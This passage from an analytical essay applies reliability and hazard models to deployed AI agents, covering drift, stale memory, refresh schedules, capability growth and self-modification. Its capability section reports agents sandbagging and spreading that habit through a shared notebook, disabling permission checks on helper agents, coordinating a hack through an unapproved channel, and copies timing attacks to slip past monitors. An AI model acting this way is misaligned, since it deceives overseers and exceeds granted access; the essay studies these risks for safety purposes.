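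Growth models predict the opposite, because the easiest flaws should be found first. These models describe ordinary bugs well, and Clark and colleagues agree that users find those fastest just after release. They argue that security flaws differ because attackers need time to learn a product. They found that 77% of the first flaws had been present in earlier versions, so these were not the easy ones to find. The quiet period, measured by the same ratio, was almost twice as long when the first flaw was new to that version, which fits the idea that attackers do better with code they know.

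The first discovery may also speed up the second, by giving attackers a method they can reuse or by drawing attention to a weak spot. In that case the rate rises after the first success, whenever that happens.

These findings are compatible with the OpenBSD record. Clark and colleagues looked at the first few flaws in each release, which usually covered a period of months, while Ozment and Schechter followed one body of code for years. Discovery could speed up at first and slow down later. An AI model that its developer replaces after six months might never reach the slow decline. If attackers took as long to learn the model as they took with ordinary software, it would spend more than half its life in the quiet period.

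This weakens the case for staged release, in which each stage without incidents justifies a larger one. Three months without accidents are some evidence about the next three, but a lack of attacks over the same period may only mean that nobody has learned how the product works yet.

### Where repair stops helping

The growth model's falling curve follows from the assumptions that every fault eventually causes a failure that somebody notices, that repairs are perfect, and that the system otherwise stays the same. Critics of the falling-hazard view can dispute any of these assumptions.

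If the example had a thirty-first fault, a catastrophic one that causes a failure once in 100,000 days on average, the overall failure rate would still fall by a factor of about 90 after 300 days of use and repair. But there would be a 99.7% chance that the catastrophic fault was still there, so the hazard that matters most would have barely changed. Developers also can't repair a fault if nobody recognises the failures it causes, as when an agent quietly reads files it has no right to see.

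A defender can reply that severe failures may share causes with minor ones. If an agent habitually looks for ways around obstacles, correcting the habit after a harmless case might also prevent a disaster. Developers can also test for rare faults instead of waiting for them to appear in use. Both points are reasonable, but they depend on knowing how the system fails, which can't be learned from a falling failure rate.

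Repairs can also add faults. Clark and colleagues consider this a minor problem in ordinary software because patches introduce only a minority of defects. A new fault that occurs often does limited harm because it is soon noticed, but a rare and severe one is worse and could go unnoticed for years.

Retraining makes this problem harder because it can change behaviour far from the fault that prompted it. In *Safe Meta-Policy Design with Risk Control*, Zhou, Li and Zhu (2026) study how often to replace a decision rule, such as one that recommends medical treatments, with a newly trained version. In their model, expected improvement grows in proportion to the time h between updates, while random variation grows only in proportion to √h. The chance that an update makes things worse is then Φ(-c√h), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and c measures how reliably training helps.

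If c is 1 when h is in months, a monthly update has a 16% chance of making the system worse and a quarterly one 4%. A year of monthly updates includes 1.9 such updates on average, compared with 0.17 for a year of quarterly updates. Waiting longer also delays real improvements, which is at odds with the aim of a tight feedback loop, though a developer could still switch off a dangerous feature at once and retrain later. Zhou and colleagues measure average performance, and an update that improves the average may still make a rare disaster more likely.

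One assumption behind this case is that the system remains the one developers repaired, and a learning system violates it outright. OpenBSD could improve with age because most of its code stayed the same. An agent that rewrites its memory, tools or weights may undo a repair or make it irrelevant. In the extreme case, a monthly change would bring back all thirty faults in the example, and users would see about 124 failures in 300 days, compared with 22 if the system changed only through repairs.

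Such an agent also makes the assumption of perfect repairs less plausible, because each change it keeps is a repair that may not have been checked. In Zhou and colleagues' model, the choice of which version to deploy does not affect the data used to train later versions. That would not hold for an agent that learns from its own work, because a bad update could affect the next one. Faults can go unnoticed in any software, and learning makes this problem worse mainly if the agent changes faster than its rare faults appear.

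The best reply is to put repairs where the agent's learning cannot change them. Pan and colleagues count both retraining and tighter controls on an agent's actions as repairs. They recommend that every action with outside effects pass through a checkpoint that the agent cannot disable or alter. Developers can also keep a test for each past failure and run all of them on every new version. OpenAI found that better results on tests built from real incidents correlated with safer behaviour in use. These measures can make reliability growth possible even for a system that keeps changing, but only against failures that someone has already seen or thought of.

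## The case that AI systems wear out

An AI system can wear out, even though software does not physically decay, when the conditions it operates in drift away from those in which developers trained and tested it. *From Failure Modes to Reliability Awareness in Generative and Agentic AI System* (Lin and Zhang, 2025) describes the reliability of AI as "a dynamic relationship" rather than a fixed property.

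### Changing inputs, users and tools

Engineers distinguish data drift, in which the inputs change, from concept drift, in which the right answer to a given input changes. A customer-service agent experiences data drift when people start asking about a new product, and concept drift when the company shortens its refund period. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025), a review of 136 papers, reports that operators often can't tell at the time whether a system's answers are right, so they watch for drift instead. Watching the inputs would reveal the questions about the new product but not the change to the refund period, because customers would keep asking the same questions about refunds.

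*Temporal quality degradation in AI models* (Vela, Sharp and colleagues, 2022) defines a model's age as the time since its last training. The researchers paired four standard types of prediction model with 32 datasets on weather, flight delays, hospital waits and share prices. For each pair, they repeatedly trained the model on a year of data ending at a random date and tested it on data from a later date. The random dates help separate the effect of age from anything unusual about a particular year. Accuracy fell with age in 91% of the 128 pairs, even though the researchers had excluded data with abrupt changes.

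Some of these models got worse gradually. One neural network stayed accurate for about a year and then deteriorated sharply, while a simpler model stayed accurate throughout on the same data. The rate of wear therefore depends on the model as well as on changes in the world. The errors of some other models rose and fell on a yearly cycle. Unlike a worn bearing, such a model can improve for months as it ages.

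Recent medical studies that test a model on patients from a later period have mixed results. They usually report the chance that the model gives a higher risk to a patient who has the outcome than to one who doesn't, so 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. *Development and Validation of a Machine Learning-Based Prediction Model for Illness Uncertainty* (2026) reported 0.724 for held-out patients from the original period and 0.663 for later patients at the same hospital. But *Predictors of conversion from major depressive disorder to bipolar disorder* (2026), which trained on patients from 2010–2015 and tested on patients from 2016–2019, reported only a small drop, from 0.747 to 0.741.

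A model can also keep ranking patients well while its probabilities become wrong. That happened in *Temporal Heterogeneity of Factors Associated with Intra-ICU Mortality* (2026), where a model of intensive care mortality came to predict too many deaths. The study's term for this is "level drift", and adjusting the baseline risk corrects it. If the importance of each risk factor has changed, the whole model needs refitting. Comparisons of two periods can't show whether a decline would continue, so they are weak evidence about the shape of the hazard.

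An agent also depends on tools and documents that other people maintain. Pan and colleagues describe a maintenance assistant that retrieves a superseded procedure and presents it as current to a technician, who follows it. No single component has obviously failed. Each change to a tool or document may make the hazard jump. If small mismatches build up at a steady pace and each adds the same amount to the hazard, the hazard rises linearly, as in a Weibull curve with k = 2.

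Software that runs for a long time can age by failing to release memory it no longer needs. Cotroneo and Cukic (2026), in *Characterizing Software Aging in GPU-Based LLM Serving Systems*, ran six 36-hour tests on servers for a small language model. Memory use rose slowly in every test. In the three main set-ups it grew by 1.8 to 157 kilobytes an hour, or at most about 110 megabytes in 30 days. Users would have noticed almost no effect, and restarting a server frees the memory.

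### Stale memories

The memory that an agent builds up from past work is a more serious source of wear. Zhu, Ro and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agents Are Aging Too*, tested agents with frozen weights and ten different memory systems. In the main experiments, each agent went through 50 simulated sessions, and the researchers asked it questions at ten points along the way. Accuracy generally fell as the sessions went on, but for different reasons in different systems:

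- A system that summarised its history lost 88% of the facts by the end when it used GPT-4o mini, an older model, and 56% when it used the newer GPT-6 Luna.
- A system that stored the raw text and searched it lost no facts. But its accuracy on those facts fell by 37 percentage points with either model, because similar entries crowded out the right one.
- Mem0, which extracts facts from conversations, often gave an old value for a fact that had since changed. It did so for 87% of such facts with GPT-4o mini and 35% with GPT-6 Luna.

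When the agents lacked the right answer, they usually gave a fluent wrong one instead of saying so, and an operator could easily miss the decline. But good design can prevent most of this decline. When GPT-6 Luna kept its own notes, it lost 9% of the facts and gave outdated values for 6% of those that had changed.

An AI assistant's memories can become outdated without the user contradicting them. For example, a user who once said they cycle to work may later mention a broken leg. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 400 such scenarios, and the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, responded correctly 55.2% of the time. In the easier half of the scenarios, it recognised 92% of the outdated facts when asked about them directly. When the question assumed the old fact was still true, such as a request for a bicycle maintenance plan, it pointed out the problem only 30% of the time.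 A prototype that checks old memories whenever new information arrives raised GPT-4o mini's score from 8.7% to 68%.

These scenarios measure how badly an agent performs with a stale memory, but the hazard also depends on how fast memories go stale. If 2% of the memories that are still accurate become outdated each month, 22% will be outdated after one year and 52% after three. The hazard from this cause would rise quickly at first and then level off, unlike a Weibull hazard with k = 2, which rises without limit. An agent can also learn unsafe habits from its memory, which is a separate problem from forgetting.

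### Long conversations

A long session can also move a model away from its training conditions, because everything said so far becomes part of the input. Li, Krishnan and Padman (2025), in *Time-To-Inconsistency*, studied this with survival analysis, the statistics of how long things last. They asked nine language models 700 questions and kept the conversations that began with a correct answer. They pressed the model with up to eight follow-ups, such as insults, false claims of expertise, or a suggested wrong answer. A conversation failed when the model first gave a wrong answer. Of the 140 conversations in a test set, 88 failed within eight rounds.

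The hazard rose sharply when a follow-up differed abruptly in meaning from the previous one. Li and colleagues estimate a hazard ratio of about 4.7 for GPT-4o. Gradual change seemed to lower the hazard, since conversations that had drifted further in total had a lower hazard after adjustment for other factors. Li and colleagues suggest that models adapt to a conversation that evolves slowly.

The protective effect of total drift is doubtful. The quarter of conversations with the most total drift had a median survival of 4.2 rounds, compared with at least 7.8 for the low-risk group. Drift also accumulates only while a conversation lasts, so longer conversations tend to have more of it whether or not it helps them last. Li and colleagues found the same pattern with two kinds of statistical model, but one of them is open to this problem because it uses summaries of drift over the whole conversation.

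Every follow-up in the experiment was also an attack, so the results show how models respond to repeated pressure. A long session without attacks might do less harm. Ord's later analysis of METR's ordinary tasks found that the hazard falls as a task goes on. The evidence that long sessions wear a model out is mixed, but if they do, the remedy is to start a new session.

### Testing whether a refresh resets the hazard

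A refresh may mean retraining a model on recent data, rebuilding its memory, updating its connections to tools, restarting a server or opening a new session. If the hazard then returns to roughly its original level, the system had worn out. If it stays high, the cause is something the refresh did not remove, such as new capabilities or wider permissions.

Operators tend to refresh a system after a bad month, and the next month would probably have been better anyway, so an improvement is only weak evidence that the refresh helped. For a fairer test, a company with a hundred ageing agents could refresh fifty at random, give both groups the same work and compare their failures.

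The refresh must also update the system to match current conditions. An engineer can replace a worn pump with a new one of the same design, but an identical copy of an outdated model is just as outdated. Restoring last year's backup would clear a cluttered memory, but the system would still lack any refund rule that had changed since then.

Many refreshes will be only partly effective. The chapter *Imperfect Preventive Maintenance* describes models in which each service reduces a unit's effective age by a fixed amount or its failure rate by some proportion. If retraining takes nine months off the effective age of a year-old system, its hazard rate returns to what it was at three months.

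### How often to refresh

When a system does wear out, its operator can refresh it on a schedule instead of waiting for it to fail. Engineers choose the interval by minimising the long-run cost per month, using a standard formula that appears in *Reliability and Preventive Maintenance for Multivariate Gamma Degradation with Shared Random Effects* (2026). If a planned refresh costs 1 and a failure costs 10, including the refresh that follows it, the cost per month is

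C(T) = (1 × S(T) + 10 × (1 - S(T))) / M(T),

where T is the planned interval, S(T) is the chance of getting through it without a failure, and M(T) is the average time until the system either fails or reaches its planned refresh.

Take a Weibull hazard with shape 2 and scale 12 months, so that S(T) = exp(-(T/12)^2). For short intervals, the chance of a failure is about (T/12)^2 and M(T) is about T, which simplifies the cost to

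C(T) ≈ 1/T + T/16.

The term 1/T is the cost of planned refreshes, which falls as they become rarer. The term T/16 is the extra cost of failures, which grows as the system gets older. The sum of the two terms is smallest when they are equal, at T = 4 months. The exact formula gives 4.04 months.

| Planned interval | Chance of failing before the refresh | Cost per month |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 0.7% | 1.06 |
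| 2 months | 2.7% | 0.63 |
| 4 months | 11% | 0.50 |
| 6 months | 22% | 0.54 |
| 12 months | 63% | 0.75 |
| No planned refresh | 100% | 0.94 |

Refreshing every four months costs about half as much as waiting for failures. Any interval from three to six months is nearly as good, so the operator doesn't need to know the curve precisely. The cost of a failure matters more, because raising it from 10 to 100 would shorten the best interval to about five weeks.

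When the shape is 1, the hazard is constant and a planned refresh cannot lower it, so the money spent on one is wasted. With the same scale and costs, refreshing every four months would cost 1.04 per month, compared with 0.83 for waiting. When the shape is below 1, a planned refresh raises the hazard, because it replaces a system that has survived its dangerous early period with one that has yet to go through it. For a shape of 0.5, the four-month schedule costs 1.80 per month, compared with 0.42 for waiting.

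A rising hazard is therefore necessary, but not always sufficient, for planned refreshes to be worthwhile. If the hazard levels off, as in the example of outdated memories, the rise may be too small to justify the expense. The formula also averages costs over many cycles of failure and refresh, so it doesn't suit an irreversible catastrophe, after which there are no more cycles.

### The sawtooth hazard

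The calculation assumes that a refresh returns the system to its best condition, but retraining or clearing memory can cause new early failures. Vela and colleagues point out that retraining can make a model forget things it had learned, and that hospitals and other high-risk users have often avoided automatic retraining for such reasons.

Replacing an AI system's model with a better one can make the system lose stored facts. In one of the memory systems that Zhu and colleagues tested, the model repeatedly rewrites a limited set of notes. When the researchers replaced Claude Haiku 4.5 with the newer Haiku 5.5 after 30 sessions, the share of stored facts that survived to session 50 was 64 percentage points lower than without the swap. Systems that stored raw text lost almost nothing.

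Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, had a similar problem in its coding agent, Claude Code. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes a change in March 2026 that was supposed to clear Claude's old reasoning once from any session that had been idle for over an hour. A bug made the software keep clearing it at every later turn, which made Claude seem "forgetful and repetitive". The change was meant to make sessions quicker to resume, but a refresh meant to cure wear could fail in the same way. The bug got past code reviews and automated tests, and Anthropic fixed it after 15 days.

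If every refresh brings early failures, the hazard jumps at each refresh, falls over the next few weeks as people find the new faults, and then climbs slowly as the system ages. Suppose early failures add 0.05 to the cumulative hazard in the month after each refresh, on top of the wear in the example above. With n evenly spaced refreshes a year, the cumulative hazard for the year is 0.05n + 1/n. One refresh gives 1.05, four give 0.45 and twelve give 0.68. The chance of at least one failure in the year is 65% with one refresh, 36% with four and 49% with twelve, so monthly refreshes are worse than quarterly ones even if they cost nothing.

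Operators can try to make early failures happen before they matter. *Some Remarks on Preventive Replacement Model* (Knopik, Migawa and colleagues, 2017) combines burn-in with planned replacement in a single policy. Anthropic now plans trial periods and gradual rollouts for any change that might make Claude less capable. A trial period works well for faults that show up quickly, but it can't reveal those that appear only after months of accumulated memory.

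A sawtooth is easy to miss in fleet-wide data. If a company refreshes its agents at different times, the average hazard can stay flat while each agent's hazard rises and falls. Plotting failures against the time since each agent's last refresh would reveal the pattern. If the hazard starts higher after each refresh than after the one before, either the refreshes are incomplete or something other than wear is making the agents more dangerous.

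## The case that the hazard escalates with capability

A hazard can also rise while an agent's performance improves. Suppose a company lets its customer-service agent issue refunds in March, gives all copies a shared memory in June and installs a stronger model in September. Each change makes the agent more useful rather than wearing it out. If the changes also make the agent more dangerous, its hazard is escalating. Clearing its memory or retraining it on recent data may not help much, because the stronger agent would still have access to the company's money.

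### What can grow after launch

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), a report on its model Claude Mythos Preview, separates the chance that a model attempts a harmful action from the chance that the attempt succeeds, much as Bouke does. Growth after launch can change either chance, as well as the damage from each successful attempt. The table shows how seven kinds of change seem most likely to affect all three.

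| What grows | Attempts | Chance of success | Damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ability, through new weights | Up or down | Up | Up |
| Lasting memory | Up if bad habits persist | Up | Up if habits spread |
| Tools and permissions | Up, with more openings | Up | Up |
| Supporting software | Possibly up | Up | Up |
| Situational awareness | Up or down | Up | Little change |
| Number of copies | Up across the fleet | Up if copies cooperate | Up |
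| Users' trust, so they check less | Little change | Up | Up, as harm lasts longer |

New weights can make a model both better behaved and more dangerous. In April 2026, Anthropic was using Mythos Preview heavily for its own coding and research. The model was a bigger advance over its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6, than earlier models had been over theirs. Anthropic considered it the best-aligned model it had released, meaning the one that best followed its developers' intentions, but also judged it more capable of working around restrictions.

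Lasting memory lets one copy's behaviour influence later copies. *AI Agent Security & Supply Chain* (2026) describes a mild case from Anthropic's risk report of August 2026. One of several research agents reasoned that its task amounted to helping data get past safety monitoring. It stopped looking for new techniques, polished old ones instead, and recorded this decision in the agents' shared notebook. Other agents then did the same, and nobody noticed for three days. The first agent's motive was arguably decent, but a harmful habit could spread in the same way.

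Tools and permissions determine what an attempt can reach. According to Anthropic's April report, Mythos Preview occasionally received relatively sensitive internal access, though not permission to manage access controls. Agents can also take permissions that nobody gave them. Anthropic later found cases in which Mythos 5.1 started helper agents with their permission checks switched off. These and other ways of getting around controls appeared in fewer than 0.01% of the outputs Anthropic monitored, and each time the model was trying to finish the user's task. Even so, a rate just below 0.01% would produce almost 100 cases a day in a system with a million daily outputs.

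Better supporting software can make the same weights more effective. In a 2026 experiment, Anthropic gave 45 agents their own virtual machines and a shared forum, and asked them to find security flaws in 15 open-source projects and review one another's findings. New software can also change what a model attempts. According to Anthropic, one remaining risk with Mythos Preview was that heavy use of an untried internal set-up would bring out previously unseen behaviour.

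More copies mean more attempts in total, even if each copy is as safe as before. Copies can also work together. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examined an incident in which OpenAI agents spent several days coordinating a hack of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, through an unapproved message board.

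A calculation in Anthropic's April report helps explain why cooperation matters. Suppose a single attack has the best chance of going unnoticed, and copies that cannot communicate attack with probability p at each of n opportunities. The chance of exactly one attack is np(1 - p)^(n-1), which for large n reaches a maximum of only about 37%, when p = 1/n. The copies would more often make no attack or several, and several are easier to catch. Copies that could coordinate could arrange to make exactly one.

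A model with situational awareness knows what it is and whether it is being tested or is in real use. Anthropic worries less about misalignment that appears only in particular contexts than about misalignment that appears almost everywhere. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), objects that the context could be a model's confidence that nobody is testing it. Misaligned behavior would then be rare in tests and more common in use. But situational awareness can also prevent harm. Mowshowitz mentions Anthropic tests in which models had unintended internet access 141,006 times and hacked real websites in three incidents. Their instructions described the setting as a simulation, so models that realized the websites were real might not have hacked them.

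Finally, people tend to check a system less when it usually succeeds. Anthropic reported in April 2026 that Mythos Preview worked more autonomously than any earlier Anthropic model. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of Anthropic's findings on the model, notes that success gives people an incentive to supervise less, and that more capable models choose methods that are harder to follow at a glance. With less checking, more harmful attempts succeed, and people may miss signs that the hazard is rising.

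These changes explain how Anthropic could regard Mythos Preview as both its best-aligned model and the one with the greatest alignment-related risk. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* quotes Anthropic's comparison with mountain guides, in which a careful, experienced guide may put clients in more danger than a careless novice because the skilled guide takes them to more dangerous places. Growing capability alone does not determine whether the hazard rises or falls, because the hazard depends on both how often a model attempts harm and how often those attempts succeed. If a new model makes half as many harmful attempts but each is four times as likely to succeed, the hazard doubles. If attempts fall by a factor of ten and the success rate only doubles, the hazard falls by 80%.

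In April, Anthropic rated the risk from Mythos Preview "very low, but higher than for previous models". According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), it raised its broad rating of misalignment risk to "low" in August, citing recent cybersecurity incidents. The change is only modest evidence of a rising hazard, because it reflects a judgement, not a measured rate. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's individual arguments still supported "very low", but it chose the higher rating to allow for uncertainty.

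### Why good motivations at launch may not last

Redwood Research's *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment* (2026), by Alex Mallen, argues that tests at launch may not describe a model's motivations later in deployment. Redwood Research is a nonprofit that studies how to reduce risks from misaligned AI.

Mallen starts with a model whose motivations are mostly benign. In rare situations, such as an especially ambitious real-world task, a copy of it might adopt a harmful long-term goal. Tests before launch could easily miss this, because they seldom give a model as many resources or as much freedom as it has in real use. The copy would then have a reason to spread the goal, since success would be more likely with more copies working towards it. Copies can influence one another through shared code or the public internet, and in future perhaps through richer kinds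 of memory or training on recent work. The influence need not be deliberate, because a copy may simply continue a pattern it finds in its input.

Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* (2026) describes a related path, in which a model that starts out seeking only good scores acquires more ambitious goals during large projects.

A model with bad goals from the start would have to be capable enough to hide them through most of its training and testing. In Mallen's scenario the model has nothing to hide at that stage, so the danger could arise in less capable models. Mallen cites xAI's chatbot Grok as a precedent. For a short time in July 2025, Grok often called itself "MechaHitler" in posts on social media. The episode suggests that an odd trait can spread during deployment, but the posts were public, so it's poor evidence that a trait could spread unnoticed.

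Mallen considered consistent, deliberate misalignment of this kind "still quite unlikely right now" because models were not reliable enough and were poor at stealth and long-term planning, but expected the risk to grow as models improved and developers let agents retain more information between tasks.

A gradual increase in sharing between copies could have a sudden effect. Suppose each copy with a bad trait passes it on to R others on average. If R is 0.5, one case leads to an average of two affected copies, including the first. If R is 0.9, it leads to ten. If R is above 1, the trait can spread through the whole fleet. A larger shared memory might raise R from 0.9 to 1.1 when all earlier clusters had been small and had died out by themselves.

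### The argument from continuity

Anthropic's April report makes the opposite inference, treating a safe record with earlier models as evidence about the next one. Anthropic believes its earlier models could not have reliably hidden a coherent harmful goal across a very large volume of use, so people should have seen warning signs if a model had pursued one. They saw none, which suggests that Anthropic's development methods do not tend to produce such goals. Anthropic gave this argument less weight for Mythos Preview than for earlier models because the jump in capability was larger, but still counted it as some evidence.

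Mallen thinks that inferring safety from the absence of earlier failures would be somewhat reasonable if the last few deployments resembled the next one. But Mallen expects growing capability to make it possible for misalignment to spread. If capability rises gradually, developers who rely on the absence of earlier failures could therefore be reassured at each step until the first failure. Even a record without attempts may mislead, since a misaligned model might not try without a good opportunity.

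This seems a good reason not to treat the record as the main evidence, but not a reason to ignore it. If the next model differs only slightly from the last and does the same work, the old record should count for a lot. If the next model has a new kind of memory and far less supervision, the old record is much weaker evidence.

Anthropic also had more specific reasons to doubt that misalignment would spread among copies of Mythos Preview. The copies communicated through text that automated monitors or staff could read, so somebody would probably notice if a large amount of worrying information reached hundreds of copies over a few days. The first attempt to spread it might also fail and alert people. These protections work best against slow attacks whose damage people can repair. Mallen largely agreed that Mythos Preview was not stealthy enough to avoid notice, but expected that to change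 soon.

The shared notebook case has evidence for both sides. A person found the problem, in plain text, before it had done much harm. But the behaviour had already spread to several agents, automated scores had looked normal throughout, and the person checked the notebook only because progress was slow.

Sceptics can also point out that training shapes a model far more strongly than a few written notes do. If training has not given a model dangerous long-term goals, notes probably won't either, and a note that helps with the next task should spread more easily than one that serves a long-term goal. This argument is persuasive for text memories, but less so for an agent whose weights keep changing as it learns from its work.

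If misalignment spreads only through memory, clearing the memory could bring the hazard back down, as it can for wear. That would not work if the misalignment had also spread to shared code, public web pages or new weights.

### State risks and step risks

A system that has stopped gaining capability can remain dangerous. *Superintelligence* (2014), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, distinguishes state risks, which come from being in a situation, from step risks, which come from moving to a new one. The EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* gives asteroids as an example of a state risk, since an asteroid of a given size is more likely to hit the Earth by 2030 than by 2029. A step risk generally does not grow with the time the move takes.

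When an operator gives an agent access to the internet, the step risk is the chance that the change itself triggers a failure. The state risk accumulates every day the agent keeps that access. It is therefore natural to count exposure to step risk in updates and exposure to state risk in days.

Bostrom applied the distinction to humanity as a whole. According to *Superintelligence 27*, a discussion of his book, he judged the state risks of life before advanced AI to be low compared with the step risk of creating it, which is a reason not to hurry. But in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), he compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal. He now finds that, from the point of view of people alive today, even a high chance of catastrophe is often worth accepting because waiting is also dangerous.

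### Gan's hazard model

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, combines the two kinds of risk in a formula for the monthly hazard of catastrophe from advanced AI:

hazard = [h(F) + k(F) × speed] × exp(-S).

F is the capability of the strongest model. It runs from 0, when AI can automate machine-learning engineering, to 1, when AI surpasses human scientists in every field.

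- h(F) is the state hazard, the danger per month of having a model with capability F in use. It continues even if capability stops growing.
- k(F) × speed is the step hazard. k(F) is the danger per unit of capability gained, and speed is the capability gained per month.
- exp(-S) is the share of the danger that remains after safety research. S is the stock of safety knowledge, and each additional 0.69 halves both hazards. In Gan's main scenario S grows by 0.086 a month, so it halves the danger every eight months.

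In that scenario, AI goes from F = 0 to F = 1 in 18 months at full speed, with a 75% chance of catastrophe along the way. The state hazard and the step hazard each contribute half of the cumulative hazard. Gan presents these figures as scenario inputs, not estimates. The 18 months and the 75% come from the judgements of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also considers a 25% chance. The table follows from Gan's formulas and main inputs.

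| Month | Capability F | Hazard per month | Chance of catastrophe so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.5% | 0% |
| 6 | 0.10 | 1.0% | 4% |
| 12 | 0.29 | 3.5% | 15% |
| 15 | 0.49 | 10% | 29% |
| 18 | 1 | 120% | 75% |

A hazard of 120% per month is a rate, not a probability. If it stayed at that level for a month, the chance of catastrophe in that month would be 70%.

The hazard rises steeply because stronger AI speeds up AI research, so capability grows faster as it increases. Safety knowledge grows too, but after 18 months it has reduced the danger by a factor of only 4.7. The chance of no catastrophe in the first year would still be 85%.

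A pause stops progress, which ends the step hazard at once, but the state hazard continues. At month 12, the two contribute equally to a total hazard of 3.5% per month. Pausing then would cut the total to 1.8% per month, and continued safety research would lower it by about 8% of its current value each month. A year's pause would add 0.13 to the cumulative hazard, but if progress then resumed at the old pace, the knowledge gained during the pause would remove 64% of the hazard still to come. The overall chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 52%.

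The same pause at the start would lower the chance to 40%, because the model in use would be less dangerous during the pause and the extra knowledge would reduce the risk throughout the rise in capability. But a year's pause at month 12 would raise the chance to 80% if safety research achieved nothing in that time.

The benefit of a pause is largely an assumption of the model. Gan chose the pace of safety learning so that a year's pause would give the 40%, a figure the AI Futures Project had suggested for a system of strict safety checks. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) acknowledges that nobody has measured how much safety research reduces the hazard. The model also simplifies by assuming that progress resumes at its old pace. Computing power keeps growing during a pause, so progress could restart faster than before (Gan, 2026, *Agreements Have a Clock*).

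Faster capability growth has two opposite effects. If the speed doubled at month 12, the hazard would rise from 3.5% to 5.3% per month. The lab would spend half as long at each level of capability, however, so the hazard per unit of capability gained would fall by a quarter. Supporters of rapid development could cite this as a reason for speed. But stronger models would also arrive before researchers had learned as much about making them safe. Which effect is larger depends mostly on how quickly safety research reduces the hazard.

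Gan's model describes the strongest AI in development rather than a deployed agent. To apply it to a deployed agent, F would have to cover everything the agent can do with its tools and permissions, and S its safeguards. An operator who stops adding tools then removes the step hazard, but the state hazard of the more powerful agent remains.

### What five years of doubling add up to

If a hazard keeps growing, a low starting rate can be misleading. Suppose a system has an annual hazard of 1% in its first year, followed by 2%, 4%, 8% and 16%. These rates add up to a cumulative hazard of 0.31, which gives a 27% chance of at least one failure in five years. At a constant 1% a year, the chance would be 5%.

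More than half of the doubling system's cumulative hazard falls in the fifth year, so its early record is not very informative. The chance of three years without a failure is 97% at the constant rate and 93% with doubling. An observer who began with even odds between the two would be only 51% confident in the constant rate after three years without a failure. Yet the chance of a failure in the fourth and fifth years would be 2% at the constant rate and 21% with doubling.

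Developers can offset such growth with better safeguards. If new capabilities double the hazard each year and the safeguards halve it, the hazard stays at 1%. It remains constant only while developers keep improving the safeguards fast enough to match the new capabilities.

### Self-modification

An agent that changes itself risks an irreversible failure with every change. If each change has a 0.1% chance of causing one, given that no earlier change has, the chance of surviving n changes is 0.999^n. That is about 90% after 100 changes, 37% after 1,000 and less than 0.005% after 10,000.

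This hazard is constant per change, but it can rise per day if the agent makes changes more often. At ten changes a day, the hazard is about 1% per day. If the agent becomes capable enough to make a hundred changes a day, the hazard rises to about 10% per day.

The risk can also differ from one change to the next. If change number n has risk p_n, the chance of surviving all the changes is

(1 - p_1) × (1 - p_2) × (1 - p_3) × ...

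When the risks p_1, p_2, p_3, ... are small, the chance of surviving all of them is close to exp(-(p_1 + p_2 + p_3 + ...)). This chance falls toward zero over time unless the risks shrink fast enough for their sum to stay finite.

| Risk of each change | Survival after 1,000 changes | After a million | If changes never stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0.1% | 37% | Almost 0% | 0% |
| 0.1% at first, halving every 100 changes | 87% | 87% | 87% |
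| 0.1% divided by the number of the change | 99.3% | 98.6% | 0% |

If the risk from the nth change is 0.1% divided by n, the risks over an endless series of changes have an infinite sum, because 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... has no limit. But that sum grows so slowly that the agent would probably survive far more changes than any real system will make. In practice, the total risk over the changes an agent will actually make matters more than whether an endless series would have a finite sum.

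An agent that gets better at checking its own work might reduce the risk of each change. But larger changes may be harder to check, and the agent may change the part of itself that does the checking. Experiments on self-evolving agents, which change their own memory, tools or weights based on experience, have begun to test which effect is stronger.

Researchers worried about long series of self-modifications well before today's language models. In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff asked how an agent could approve a successor that would keep the agent's goals and approve further successors in the same way. In their basic set-up, an agent makes a change only if it can prove mathematically that the change serves its goals, so the risk per change is zero if the proof's assumptions hold.

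The obstacle in the title comes from Löb's theorem, a relative of Gödel's incompleteness theorems. It implies that a consistent logical system strong enough for basic arithmetic cannot prove that everything it proves is true. An agent that relies on such a system therefore can't give a general proof that a successor relying on the same system will act correctly. It can approve a successor that uses a weaker system, but then each successor would have to be weaker than the last. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found technical ways around the obstacle, but considered them only partial solutions. They did not solve the problem of how an agent that reasons with probabilities should judge its own changes.

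Today's agents usually test a change instead of proving it safe, so each change carries some risk. After 3,000 changes without a failure, the rule of three would give a 95% upper confidence bound of about 0.1% on the risk per change. At that level of risk, the chance of making the next 1,000 changes without a failure would be about 37%, even if later changes were no riskier than earlier ones.

This calculation counts only irreversible failures. If operators caught and reversed 99% of the changes that would otherwise be fatal, the risk per change would fall from 0.1% to 0.001%, and the chance of surviving 1,000 changes would rise to 99%. They would have to notice bad changes in time and keep an earlier version that the agent could not alter.

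## Does a falling failure curve show a falling hazard?

The four views predict different hazard curves, but plotting how often systems fail over time may not show which view is right. Most failure curves combine many systems or tasks, and a combined curve can fall even when the hazard of every system in it is constant or rising. This problem arose in a 2026 dispute over METR's data on AI agents. The dispute was about hazards within a task, but the same reasoning applies to a fleet of agents in the months after launch.

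### The Weibull fits

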